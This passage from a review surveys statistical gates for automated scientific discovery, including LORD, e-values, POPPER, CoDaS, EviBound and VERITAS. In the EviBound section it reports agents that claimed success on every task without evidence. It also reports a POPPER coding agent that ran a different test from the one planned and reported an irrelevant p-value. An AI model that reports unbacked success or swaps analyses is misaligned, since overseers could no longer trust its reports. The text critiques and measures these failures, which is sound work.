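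Computers round numbers, so Sargsyan also checked the arithmetic. In one constructed example, rounding pushed a threshold over the budget by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is far too small to matter. A second machine-checked proof rules out any excess for the settings used in the experiments.

The validity of the p-values is the only condition without a proof, and it is the most likely to fail. The tiny p-values from the faulty t-test in the wine study would also have passed LORD's thresholds.

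Independence is also hard to achieve. Testing each hypothesis on separate held-out cases provides it, but leaves less data for each test. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that the guarantee still holds when nearby tests are positively related. Javanmard and Montanari give a stricter version of LORD that allows any dependence between p-values, but it gives each test a smaller error budget as the total number of tests grows. That version still requires every p-value to be valid on its own, which may not hold when the loop chooses a hypothesis after looking at the data used to test it. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, uses a similar budget but claims no FDR guarantee because the search scores every candidate on the same market history.

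### What the correction costs

Sargsyan simulated a loop that tests 2,000 hypotheses in sequence, 10% of them real, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg rows below are calculations from the same assumptions, not results of the simulation.

| Method | Real effects found, out of 200 | False positives | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 0.05 | 128 | about 90 | 41% | 64% |
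| LORD | 58 | fewer than 1 | 1.1% | 29% |
| Bonferroni | about 41 | fewer than 1 | below 1% | 20% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 79 | about 4 | 4.5% | 40% |

LORD removes nearly all of the false findings but misses 70 real effects that the fixed cut-off would have found. Benjamini–Hochberg does better because it is applied after all 2,000 p-values are available. Bonferroni, which requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance, finds fewer real effects than LORD.

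LORD's FDR was 1.1% against a target of 5%, so it left much of its permitted error unused. The main reason is that its list of fractions has to last for an endless series of tests, and the first 10,000 fractions add up to only 0.384. A loop that stops after 2,000 tests therefore leaves more than 60% of its starting budget and of every refund unspent. A designer who knows roughly how long the loop will run could choose fractions that fall faster.

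Newer rules also recover some of the power. LORD++ adds the full α to its error budget after every discovery except the first. SAFFRON estimates how many of the candidates are real and relaxes its thresholds when many seem to be. In simulations of 1,000 tests, Robertson and colleagues found that SAFFRON had more power than LORD++ once more than 5% of the candidates were real, and more than Benjamini–Hochberg when most were. All of these rules assume valid p-values. Sargsyan's simulation does too, since it draws its p-values directly from a formula, so it tests only the error accounting.

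Sargsyan also ran the complete system on the larger artificial dataset, this time with W₀ at 0.025:

| Test | Proposed change | Real improvement? | p-value | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radial basis function kernel | Yes | 0.00005 | 0.00134 | Discovery |
| 2 | Polynomial kernel | Yes | 0.0008 | 0.00163 | Discovery |
| 3 | Refitting the same linear model | No | 1.00 | 0.00188 | Not significant |
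| 4 | Tuned radial basis function kernel | Yes | 0.00005 | 0.00074 | Discovery |
| 5 | Negligible change in regularisation | No | 1.00 | 0.00197 | Not significant |

The three real improvements that the permutation test detected also pass LORD's stricter thresholds. LORD can therefore accept real improvements, but five tests with large effects are weak evidence of how often it would accept modest ones. The result also depends on the starting budget. If the loop had started with the smaller budget of 0.005 and tested the polynomial kernel first, the threshold would have been 0.00027 and this real improvement would have failed. Testing the most promising candidates first raises power, provided that the loop ranks them without using the test data.

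### Thresholds that a permutation test cannot reach

A permutation test with B shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). Reaching a threshold of 0.00027 therefore takes about 3,700 shuffles, and even then the real score must beat every shuffled score. A gate that runs 1,000 shuffles cannot get a p-value below about 0.001, so it will fail the first candidate however strong the effect is.

It will also fail every later candidate, because LORD's thresholds rise only after a discovery. Although each gate works as designed, together they will make the loop produce a long list of null results that looks like careful science.

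Tests also need more shuffles as a run without discoveries gets longer. With the same starting budget of 0.005, the threshold after 99 tests without a discovery is about 0.000002, and reaching it takes roughly 480,000 shuffles.

With a small dataset, even trying every possible shuffle may not give a small enough p-value. The smartwatch study of ten people has only 252 ways to assign the depression labels, so its p-value cannot fall below about 0.004. A two-sided sign-flip test needs at least 13 cases on which the two models differ to reach a p-value of 0.00027.

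A loop can check for this problem before it runs a test. If the test cannot pass, running it would waste part of the budget, so the loop can add shuffles, collect more data or postpone the candidate instead.

### Evidence that multiplies

LORD tests each hypothesis once. A broad claim, such as "this gene regulates that immune signal", can be tested in many ways, and a loop may need to combine the results and stop once it has enough evidence. E-values allow this. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as a gambler's winnings from bets against the null hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. A gambler who turns one unit into 20 has either been very lucky or is playing an unfair game.

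The gambler stakes all the winnings on each new bet, so the e-values multiply. Suppose three tests of a claim give e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12. Starting with 1 unit, the gambler has 4 units after the first test, 2 after the second and 24 after the third. At α = 0.05 the pass mark is 1/α = 20, so the claim passes.

The loop may stop as soon as the product reaches 20. To see why, suppose the null hypothesis is true and the gambler plans to stop at 20 units. No stopping plan makes a fair game profitable, so the gambler's average final holding is at most one unit. If the gambler reached 20 in more than 5% of games, those games alone would push the average above one. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however many tests the loop runs and however often it checks. This result is Ville's inequality, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applies it to surveys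 that researchers monitor as the answers arrive. Ordinary p-values don't provide this guarantee, as the repeated testing in the hippocampus example showed.

The loop must include its losing bets in the product. If it dropped the 0.5 from the example, the product would be 48 instead of 24, and the 5% limit would no longer hold.

### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this method into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its claims. Given a claim in ordinary language, POPPER works in rounds:

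1. An LLM that sees only the names and descriptions of the available data proposes a narrower hypothesis to test.
2. Another LLM scores how relevant the proposed test is to the claim, and the system discards proposals with low scores.
3. A coding agent runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the running total.
5. The claim passes if the total reaches 1/α. Otherwise, the system starts another round until it reaches its limit on tests.

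The conversion formula is e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. In the team's worked example κ is 0.5, so e = 0.5/√p. Under the null hypothesis, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so e averages exactly 1. The conversion reduces power somewhat. At α = 0.1, a single test needs p = 0.0025 to reach the pass mark of 10, although two tests with p = 0.025 each can reach it together.

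In one example, the system tested the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. A test of physical interactions between proteins gave p = 1.0, for an e-value of 0.5. A test of whether ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues gave p = 0.0088, which brought the combined e-value to 2.67. The next test produced no p-value, and judging by the final combined e-value, the system counted it as 0.5. A test of rare gene variants then gave p = 0.00047, which raised the combined e-value to about 31, and the claim passed at α = 0.1.

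The researchers measured false positives by shuffling the columns of each dataset so that no claim could be true. One benchmark, DiscoveryBench, takes its claims from published research in six fields. The other two concern genes that may regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. The target error rate was 10%:

| Benchmark | POPPER's false positives | POPPER's power | False positives without the relevance check | False positives with Fisher's method |
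|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 26.4% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method is an older way to combine p-values that assumes independent tests and does not allow early stopping. A single coding agent without POPPER's repeated tests kept its error rate below 10%, but it confirmed only 38% of the real claims on DiscoveryBench and at most 2% of those about genes. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians tried some of the interleukin-2 tasks. Their error rates and power were similar to POPPER's, though the sample was too small to reveal modest differences, and they took almost ten times as long.

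These figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long superseded. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives on the interleukin-2 benchmark rose to 78%. The theorem behind POPPER was the same, but the p-values that went into it were invalid. Newer models still make such mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 identified outliers in a dataset, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a false discovery.

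Each e-value must also be valid given everything the system has already seen. If two tests use tables that include the same patients, a chance pattern in those patients can count as evidence twice. Hiding the data from the LLM that designs the tests does not prevent this.

### Does each test follow from the claim?

POPPER's guarantee assumes that if the main claim is false, the effect in every narrower test is absent too. In the ZAP70 example, if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, its activity should not be correlated with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. But two genes that are both active mainly in immune cells will show this correlation even if neither affects the other. The correlation test can correctly reject its own null hypothesis and still add false support to the main claim. In the example, this test multiplied the total evidence by more than five.

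The shuffled data cannot be used to measure how often this happens, because shuffling removes the correlation along with any real regulation. The error rates of 8% to 10% mean that POPPER rarely finds support for a claim in shuffled data, but they do not measure how often it accepts false claims about real genes, whose activity is correlated for many other reasons.

In the relevance check, the LLM scores a test from 0.1 to 1.0 on its strength as evidence, its connection to the mechanism and its predictive value. The correlation test could score well on all three. POPPER does prompt the LLM that designs each test to say whether the test's null hypothesis must be true when the main claim is false, but neither the relevance check nor any other check confirms the answer.

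The check is somewhat lenient even as a measure of relevance. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests on the same scale and found 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the LLM. The correlation between the human and LLM scores was 0.55.

Without the check, the false positive rate rises to 34%, so it still removes many bad tests. But some bad tests pass it, and other tests go wrong later. In one false positive, POPPER planned to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affected immune traits related to interleukin-2. The coding agent instead looked up variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and converted a stored score into a tiny p-value that was irrelevant to interleukin-2. Across 128 failed runs, which include missed effects as well as false positives, the most common fault was misreading a p-value (36%). In 17%, the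 test did not follow from the claim.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) praises POPPER for directing agents to try to refute claims instead of building stories around them, but notes that it works only on existing databases. A new experiment could settle the ZAP70 question more directly. If researchers switched the gene off in some cells and interleukin-2 production did not change, the correlation across tissues would be only weak evidence that the gene affects production.

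### Many claims, each with its own running total

POPPER limits the chance of accepting each false claim, not the share of accepted claims that are false. If one claim in ten is true, a test with 60% power and a 10% false-positive rate will leave 60% of the accepted claims false.

Huang and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. A Bonferroni correction would divide α by the number of claims. The e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, controls the FDR even when the claims depend on one another. To accept k of N claims, it requires each accepted claim to have an e-value of at least N/(αk). With 200 claims and α at 0.1, accepting 20 of them requires e-values of at least 100. A system that stops testing each claim when its combined e-value reaches 10 will rarely have enough evidence, so it would have to test for longer.

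Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, combine e-values with an error budget for agents that search for trading rules. When the agent registers a new rule, it assigns the rule a share of the budget, and only later data count as evidence. If the total budget is 0.05, a rule with a quarter of it needs an e-value of 4/0.05 = 80 to pass. The shares cannot total more than one, and unlike LORD, the method never returns any of the budget, even when the agent abandons a rule.

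The researchers simulated 3,000 searches in which every score was a coin flip and the agent registered whichever candidates had done best recently. Repeated ordinary significance tests accepted at least one worthless candidate in 93% of the searches. Testing each candidate separately against an e-value threshold of 20 reduced this to 18.4%, and sharing one budget among the candidates reduced it to 1.77%. The e-values alone made it safe to check one candidate repeatedly, but they did not correct for the number of candidates.

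That protection made the gate slow. In another simulation, based on market data, 24 rules shared the budget equally, so each needed an e-value of 480. The researchers gave one rule a real gain of about 14% a year before costs. The gate accepted that rule in 70% of runs, after a median of 2,327 trading days, or about nine years.

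## Turning test results into labels and reports

After the permutation tests, stability checks and correction for multiple testing, a discovery loop has a list of passes and failures for each candidate. It must then turn that list into a verdict and report the verdict accurately in prose. CoDaS, Google's system for finding candidate biomarkers in smartwatch and phone data, uses written rules for both steps. Kim and colleagues ran it on three cohorts: 7,497 US adults with depression scores, 497 university students with scores from a shorter questionnaire (704 records, because some took part in several years), and 1,078 adults with blood tests for insulin resistance.

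### The eleven checks

In each round of the search, CoDaS applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all the associations it has tested. The survivors face eleven checks, which ordinary code runs separately from the language models:

| Question | Check | A candidate fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reappear in other people? | Held-out confirmation | The correlation changes direction in participants set aside for this check |
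| Could chance explain it? | Permutation test | It does not stand out from 1,000 shuffles |
| | Bootstrap stability | Its 95% interval includes zero |
| Does it depend on a few people or one method? | Leave-one-out | Removing any one person reverses its sign |
| | Subgroup consistency | It does not hold in both halves of the cohort |
| | Method triangulation | It loses significance under other correlation measures |
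| Does something else explain it? | Confounding sensitivity | It disappears after adjustment for demographics and biomarkers already accepted |
| Is it the outcome in disguise? | Construct validity (hard gate) | Its correlation with the outcome is above 0.85 |
| | Construct independence (hard gate) | Its components correlate strongly with the outcome |
| Do the numbers agree? | Interval consistency (hard gate) | The estimate and the midpoint of its interval have opposite signs |
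| Does it separate cases from non-cases? | Discriminative signal | It scores below 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 |

### From checks to labels

The code then assigns a label:

1. It rejects a candidate that fails any hard gate, or that fails the held-out, permutation and bootstrap checks together.
2. It labels a candidate "screened" if it passes at least 70% of the checks that apply, including four core ones: held-out confirmation, permutation, bootstrap and interval consistency.
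3. It labels a candidate "conditional" if it passes 40% to 70%, or if it qualifies as screened but has a marginal effect size.
4. It rejects the rest.

When all eleven checks apply, a candidate needs eight passes to be screened and five to be conditional.

The correlation between depression and night-to-night variation in sleep length was 0.252 among the 7,497 adults, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.27, so it easily passed the bootstrap check. It was also far too weak to suggest that the sleep measure was a copy of the depression score. The candidate was labeled "screened", which in this system means only that it passed all eleven checks.

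The depression questionnaire asks about sleep problems, so part of the correlation may still come from measuring bad sleep twice. The construct gates are designed to detect near-copies of the outcome, and an overlap of one question in eight is too small to trigger them.

Squared blood glucose shows why the system needs hard gates. The insulin-resistance score is calculated from fasting glucose and fasting insulin, so CoDaS bars both from the search. The system still generated squared glucose as a candidate, and it passed ten of the eleven checks. A plain 70% rule would have accepted it as a strong finding. CoDaS rejected it because glucose is already part of the formula for the outcome.

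The published labels do not always follow the published rules. In the two larger cohorts, all 21 conditional candidates passed at least nine checks, so none got that label by falling in the 40–70% band. Most were downgraded for reasons such as a borderline effect size, but Kim and colleagues give no cut-off for that. Late-night "doomscrolling" and a measure of how closely one step count resembles the next both passed all eleven checks, yet doomscrolling (a correlation of 0.177) is labelled conditional, while the step-count measure, with a weaker correlation (0.072), is labelled screened.

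The paper's labels for the student cohort depart further from the rules. Variation in the time of falling asleep passed four of eleven checks, below the 40% floor, so the rules would reject it. The paper calls it "exploratory" and cites it in the abstract alongside the sleep finding from the adult cohort. The length of incoming evening phone calls passed eight checks, but its correlation with depression went from −0.145 in the discovery data to +0.435 in the held-out data, and the paper calls it "unstable". Both labels describe the evidence fairly, but the rules don't provide for either, so neither was pre-committed.

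### Why eleven passes are not eleven pieces of evidence

Suppose a worthless candidate has a 5% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all three with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If the tests always agree, it gets the same three passes 5% of the time, or 400 times as often.

Several of the CoDaS checks nearly always agree. A permutation test and a 95% bootstrap interval test almost the same thing, and the three correlation measures in the triangulation check are computed from the same two variables in the same people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe the battery as a structured audit after the fact, rather than eleven separate significance tests.

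With a large sample, the overlap is almost complete. Among 7,497 people, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.012, so the sleep correlation is about 22 standard errors from zero. No plausible shuffle will match it, and removing one person cannot reverse it. The step-count correlation, at 0.072, explains only about half of one per cent of the variation in ranked depression scores, but it is still six standard errors from zero. It passed every test mostly because the cohort is large.

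Noise easily passes other checks. A column of random numbers will not correlate with the outcome above 0.85, has no components related to the outcome, and nearly always has an estimate and an interval that agree in sign. It therefore passes three of the hard gates before any check of whether the association is real. The held-out check is the most valuable of the eleven because it can use people who played no part in the discovery. But the paper describes it as a check on direction, and if it requires nothing more, a chance finding will pass it half the time.

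A sounder rule would count each group of related checks once, or require a pass in every group. Better still, the designers could measure how often the full set of checks accepts a false candidate, which would not require working out how the checks overlap.

Kim and colleagues report no such measurement. The permutation check shuffles the outcome for one candidate at a time, after the search has chosen it, and they do not report running the complete system on shuffled or null data. The closest evidence is an experiment on two of the eleven checks, confounding and subgroup consistency. The researchers applied these checks to 70% of each dataset and tested the surviving features on the other 30%. In the metabolic cohort, the checks raised the share of features that were significant again by 12 percentage points, whereas dropping the same number of features at random lowered it by 3. In the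 adult depression cohort, the share rose by about 4 points with the checks and 1 point with random removal. The two checks therefore favour features that reappear, but the experiment does not show how many false candidates are labelled "screened".

The missing test, shuffling the depression scores among participants and repeating the whole search 20 times, would have cost only about $80 in language-model fees. One run on the adult depression data took about eight hours and cost an estimated $3.91, and the runs could be done in parallel.

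The paper also states, "None of these checks were preregistered". The checks are part of the program, so a run cannot change them. But there is no evidence that the designers chose the eleven checks, or the 70% and 40% thresholds, before seeing results from these three cohorts. They fixed the outcome in advance for two cohorts. For the students, an AI agent chose the outcome because it had the fewest missing values.

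### Tying the report to the computed numbers

A correct label is of little use if the report misstates it. CoDaS computes every reportable number before any language model starts writing, and stores them in a list called the Fact Sheet. The list covers sample sizes, model performance, and counts of features and accepted candidates. Each language model that drafts a section receives the list with an instruction to copy the values exactly.

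Because models do not always follow instructions, a numeric verification pass then searches each draft for the kinds of number they often get wrong. It replaces a wrong value with the stored one and logs the change, but only when the two are fairly close, to avoid changing a number that refers to something else. If the draft has 7,479 participants instead of 7,497, the pass can fix it. If the draft has 704, the count from another cohort, the pass may leave it unchanged, and a final comparison of every section with the Fact Sheet then has to catch the error.

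Five more rules remove weak material before the system assembles the report:

- It drops a regression table when the predictors overlap so much that the variance inflation factor exceeds 50.
- It drops machine-learning results when the best model scores below 0.55 on the guessing scale, or predicts a continuous outcome worse than the average would.
- It drops results when performance on the training data is more than five times the cross-validated performance.
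- It drops rankings of important features when every model performs at chance.
- It shows at most two members of any family of similar features in a summary plot.

These rules keep readers from taking a meaningless table seriously, but they can also hide a failure that readers should know about. In the student cohort, the main model scored 0.535. If no other model in the table reached 0.55, the second rule would remove the table, and with it the evidence that the sensors hardly predicted depression, while the individual correlations could stay in the report. Printing the table with a warning would be more honest.

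Experts who read the reports without knowing which system had produced them found few errors in those from CoDaS. They raised three concerns in 21 assessments of CoDaS reports, compared with 42 concerns in 42 assessments of reports from two rival systems. One of the three was a confidence interval that did not contain its own estimate. The interval-consistency gate would miss this error because it compares only the signs. Kim and colleagues did not test which safeguard, if any, kept the count low.

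Copying checks also cannot detect an error in the stored number. The researchers' own paper seems to contain such an error. It reports a p-value below 0.001, after correction for multiple testing, for the students' sleep-timing correlation of 0.126. With 704 records, the uncorrected p-value is already about 0.0008. Benjamini–Hochberg could leave it below 0.001 only if at least 80% of the associations tested in that round had p-values that small. That is hard to believe, because the paper lists four stronger correlations from the same cohort with corrected p-values between 0.049 and 0.073. A program could catch this by recomputing the value from the correlation, the sample size and the list of tests.

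A simpler safeguard is to check that the work behind a claim was done. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with one gate before each task and another after it. Before the run, an agent must name the record, files and measurements that would prove success, and the first gate rejects placeholders such as "to be generated". After the run, the second gate queries the experiment log and passes the claim only if the run exists, its status is "finished", it produced every promised file, and any required measurements are within their stated ranges.

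Chen compared three versions on eight small computing tasks, using a language model that is now long out of date. With prompts alone, the agents claimed success on all eight tasks and had evidence for none. With only the second gate, the reported rate of false claims was 25%, and with both gates it was zero. This difference overstates the benefit of adding the first gate, because the second gate had blocked the claim in both of the failures counted against it. The first gate prevented wasted runs rather than false reports.

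EviBound checks that evidence exists but not that the statistics are sound, so the faulty t-test from the wine study would pass if it finished and saved its files. When a measurement falls outside its agreed range, EviBound sends the agreement back for revision, on the grounds that the criteria may have been too strict. That kind of retry is harmless when a file is missing, but for a scientific result it changes the criteria for passing after the result is known.

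### What the clinicians confirmed

Kim and colleagues also asked twelve physicians and physicians in training to rate 17 candidates from the three cohorts, which took the panel about 25 hours in all. The clinicians' validity ratings (how likely an association was to be genuine) correlated at 0.67 with the system's "confidence tiers".

It would be easy to read this as support for the screened, conditional and rejected labels. But the tiers in question are a different set: "established", "supported" and "emerging", which record how much earlier literature supports each association. So the correlation means that clinicians found well-known associations more believable than new ones. Grouping the published ratings by the labels that came out of the battery gives a different picture:

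| Label | Candidates rated | Mean validity rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 10 | 3.85 |
| Conditional | 3 | 3.75 |
| Exploratory | 2 | 3.21 |
| Unstable | 1 | 1.75 |
| Rejected | 1 | 4.83 |

The clinicians hardly distinguished screened candidates from conditional ones, though three conditional candidates are too few to settle much. They gave their highest credibility rating to the one candidate CoDaS had rejected, the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol. The researchers had deliberately included it as a real association that adds nothing to routine blood tests. The panel agreed, rating its added value at only 1.50, which is a good sign about the panel. CoDaS can therefore reject a candidate because it is redundant, not only because it is false, but it does so inconsistently. It accepted HDL cholesterol and the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL, which are just as routine.

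The clinicians gave evening phone calls the lowest rating, and several cited the reversal on held-out data. They had no participant-level data, so they must have learned of the reversal from the material they were shown. Their judgement was sensible, but they did not discover the fault independently. They could also see each effect size, and their validity ratings followed effect size even more closely (0.77) than they followed the tiers.

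The review was more useful for assessing what the battery does not test. The average rating was 3.69 for validity but only 2.37 for added value and 2.34 for confidence to act on the result for a patient. One clinician gave the sleep-variation candidate the lowest possible validity rating because it overlapped with the sleep question, while the other eleven rated it 4 or 5. Averaging the ratings hides this objection, which was the best the panel raised. Only one of the twelve clinicians was a psychiatric specialist, although nine of the 17 candidates concerned depression.

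### Fixed rules or language-model critics

Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, leave the label entirely to code. Their system tests hypotheses about heart and brain scans, and assigns one of four labels:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p below 0.05, in the predicted direction |
| Refuted | p below 0.05 in the opposite direction, or p of 0.05 or more with power of at least 80% |
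| Underpowered | p of 0.05 or more with power below 80% |
| Invalid | The data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

Power here is the chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, which the researchers set separately for each hypothesis. In one comparison of brain tumours, only 13 patients had the relevant genetic change and the power was 38%, so a non-significant result is labelled "underpowered" rather than "refuted".

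The label depends on that smallest effect, though. With 30 patients in each group, power is 86% for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations and 48% for a difference of 0.5. The same non-significant result is therefore labeled "refuted" if the smallest effect is set at 0.8 and "underpowered" if it is set at 0.5.

"Refuted" is also too strong a word even when power is adequate. Suppose the smallest important difference is 0.5 standard deviations, power to detect it is 80%, and the result is p = 0.06. The estimated difference is then about 0.34, with a 95% interval reaching almost 0.7. The effect would be labeled "refuted" under the rule, even though the data are compatible with a difference larger than 0.5. An equivalence test would be inconclusive here, because it requires the interval to exclude every effect large enough to matter.

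The language-model agents in VERITAS write their own verdict of yes, no or inconclusive without seeing the label. With GPT-5.2, 20% of the "yes" verdicts did not have a "supported" label. The rate of "yes" verdicts with a missing or non-significant p-value was only 0.4%, so few of these disagreements were about significance. In the rest, the result was significant but invalid or in the wrong direction. Keeping the verdict separate from the label lets a person find and investigate such disagreements.

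Fixed code always produces the same label from the same numbers, and no argument can change it. Its designers can lock the rule in advance and measure its error rates on thousands of null datasets with little computation. The language-model judges that Wei and colleagues tested did badly by comparison.

But fixed code applies its rule even when the analysis is bad. One VERITAS hypothesis linked a gene mutation to the size of the brightly enhancing part of a tumour, and the true association was among the strongest in the benchmark. In four of five runs, the agents adjusted for tumour grade, which is part of how the mutation has its effect. The adjustment removed the association (p = 0.59), so the code labelled the hypothesis "refuted", which was the correct label under its rule despite the bad analysis.

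A critic that understood the biology might have objected. Language-model critics are useful because they can raise problems that nobody wrote a rule for. In CoDaS, one model argues against each candidate and another argues for it. For example, the critic pointed out that a shared cause might explain the link between night-time app use and depression, a possibility that adjusting for measured variables cannot rule out.

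The evidence that such critics improve verdicts is weak. Kim and colleagues credit theirs with catching the squared glucose, and report that such disguised copies once pushed the share of variation explained to 96%. But in that run they had also switched off the analysis that compares candidates with the barred variables. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so squared glucose has a rank correlation of exactly 1 with glucose, and a line of code can find it. When the researchers removed only the debate, the number of candidates that passed rose from 35 to 46 in the adult depression cohort, fell from 49 to 42 in the metabolic cohort and stayed at 48 among the students. These were single runs, so the differences may be noise.

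Stoffl and colleagues tested their critic over ten runs per hypothesis, using small open models. The final verdicts were 71.4% accurate with the critic and 73.2% accurate without it. Extending the critic from coding to planning and interpretation as well lowered accuracy to 66.5%. It labelled testable hypotheses untestable and recommended adjusted analyses where a simple comparison was right. The second error is the one that hid the tumour association. A stronger model might do better.

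A designer can still use a critic if code sets the highest label that the test results allow and the critic can only lower that label or request another test. A persuasive defence of squared glucose could not then raise its label. This reduces power, because mistaken objections lower the labels of real findings, so the system should record each objection beside the label that the code would have given.

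## Findings that pass the tests and are still empty or confounded

A gate can work as designed and still not test the claim the system reports. In the earlier two-hospital example, a significance test would correctly detect a difference between the groups, but the difference came from the scanners, not the disease.

### A model that predicts itself and contains nothing

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example. Scientists often replace a complicated system with a reduced one that tracks fewer quantities, such as a few regional averages instead of thousands of local temperatures. A standard test of such a reduction is closure, which requires that the future values of the few quantities be predictable from those quantities alone.

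A reduction that maps every state to zero never changes value, so the law "nothing changes" predicts it perfectly. But it contains no information about the original system.

The researchers tried this empty model on a public collection of chaotic systems, 129 of which suited their method. They fitted its law on some trajectories and scored it on others, and it passed on 124 systems. On the other five, translating zero back into a full state produced an undefined calculation, and a version without that step passes on all 129. Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem because the model is not overfitted. Rewarding simplicity would make the problem worse because no model is simpler.

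The remedy was to test something that a useful reduction must keep. The researchers chose some observables (measurable quantities of the original system) before the evaluation, reconstructed them from the reduced description, and computed

preservation = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared variation of the observables around their mean).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. With a pass mark of 0.5, the empty model failed on all 129 systems.

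A gate that rejected everything would also have done this, so the researchers built 24 systems for which the correct reduction was known. In each, some quantities change slowly while others quickly die away, and the correct reduction keeps the slow ones. They added three null candidates per system: the constant model, a random reduction, and one that keeps only the fast quantities. Closure alone accepted 47 of the 72 nulls. Closure and preservation together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 true reductions. When the discovery system had to estimate the reductions itself, only 17 of its 24 estimates passed. Small errors are enough to fail the gate, since true reductions failed when tilted by between two and five degrees.

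These results are less general than they look. The 72 nulls come from three constructions, each repeated 24 times. On the 129 chaotic systems, none of the discovery system's own serious candidates passed, because it proposes only linear reductions and chaotic systems in this set need curved ones. So there is no evidence yet that the gate would accept a good reduction of a chaotic system.

### Three rates for judging a gate

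The study distinguishes a descriptive test, which measures a property of the candidate such as closure, from a consequence test, which checks something else that should hold if the claim is right. It then defines three rates:

- **Null acceptance rate:** the share of deliberately empty or misleading candidates that the gate accepts.
- **Positive acceptance rate:** the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts.
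- **Consequence agreement rate:** the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that the consequence test supports.

Closure alone has a null acceptance rate of 65% (47/72). Adding preservation lowers it to zero, with a positive acceptance rate of 100% for true reductions and 71% for estimated ones. None of the three rates is a false discovery rate. The first two depend on which cases the designers thought to include, and the third depends on how good the consequence test is.

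The researchers found the same gap in three other kinds of claim, using physics problems they had constructed:

| Claim | Descriptive test | Consequence test | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a theory is redundant | Changing it everywhere alters no measurement | Change it in one place only | Separates one redundancy from four real symmetries |
| A conservation law also holds in another system | Measurements of the two systems match (2 of 6 false cases pass) | The quantity stays constant in the other system | Accepts 6 of 6 true cases and 0 of 6 false ones |
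| Something unseen carries away missing charge | The imbalance is statistically significant | The imbalance exceeds 6% of the input | Ignores calibration errors and recovers a hidden charge of 1.192 (true value 1.200) |

The last consequence test can miss a real effect. When a real unseen carrier took 5% of the charge, the imbalance was 31 standard errors from zero, but the gate still did not flag it. A measuring device that reads 5% low would have produced the same imbalance.

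### Names for the parts of a neural network

The same study examined claims about the inside of neural networks, such as the claim that a particular map translates one network's internal activity into another's. Researchers often compare networks using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of activity patterns. The CKA formula does not include the map, so rotating the map at random ruins the translation but leaves the score unchanged.

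The descriptive test accepted a map if either CKA or R², the share of variation that the map predicts on held-out data, was above 0.5. It accepted 12 of 20 nulls for language models and 12 of 15 for models of protein sequences. The consequence test altered activity in one network, used the map to carry the change to the other, and checked whether both networks' outputs shifted in the same way. It rejected every null and accepted the genuine map in all seven comparisons. CKA caused most of the descriptive test's false acceptances, since R² alone would have accepted only two of the 35 nulls. But R² alone would also have rejected at least two of the three genuine protein maps.

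The other experiment concerned sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into thousands of features. Researchers usually name a feature after the concept that most often accompanies it. Here the concept was the next word or word fragment in the text. A name passed the enrichment test if that concept was more than four times as common when the feature was active as overall. The test rejected all 16 nulls, so it looked excellent by the usual standard of negative controls.

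The researchers then took 600 of the most enriched features and removed each one's contribution from the network. If a feature's name is right, predictions of that concept should get worse by more than other predictions do. The removal test supported the names of 45% of the 405 features with enough data to judge, compared with 0.5% for matched controls (features about as active, but with other names). Enrichment is therefore real evidence of what a feature does, but the removal test did not support more than half of the 405 names.

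Some of those names may still be right, because a consequence test can also miss real effects. To measure this, the researchers removed directions they knew should affect a given concept. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller language model. In the larger model, removing these directions often had the opposite of the intended effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. Activating a feature where it is normally inactive supported some names that removal had not, but 30% of the names were supported by neither method.

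The control rate of 0.005 is less reliable than the 0.45. The researchers had locked an analysis plan, and its first run gave 0.46 against a control rate of 0.07. After seeing that result, they changed how they defined a concept, removed a feature and scored the controls. The final rule combines three controls for each feature, and using only one raises the control rate to 0.02. The gap is large under every version. The researchers also acknowledge that the 16 nulls were easy to reject. The one meant to imitate a real feature kept almost none of that feature's enrichment.

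### A scanner that looks like a disease

An empty model is easy to recognise on inspection, but a confounded finding contains a real pattern and can pass nearly every check described so far.

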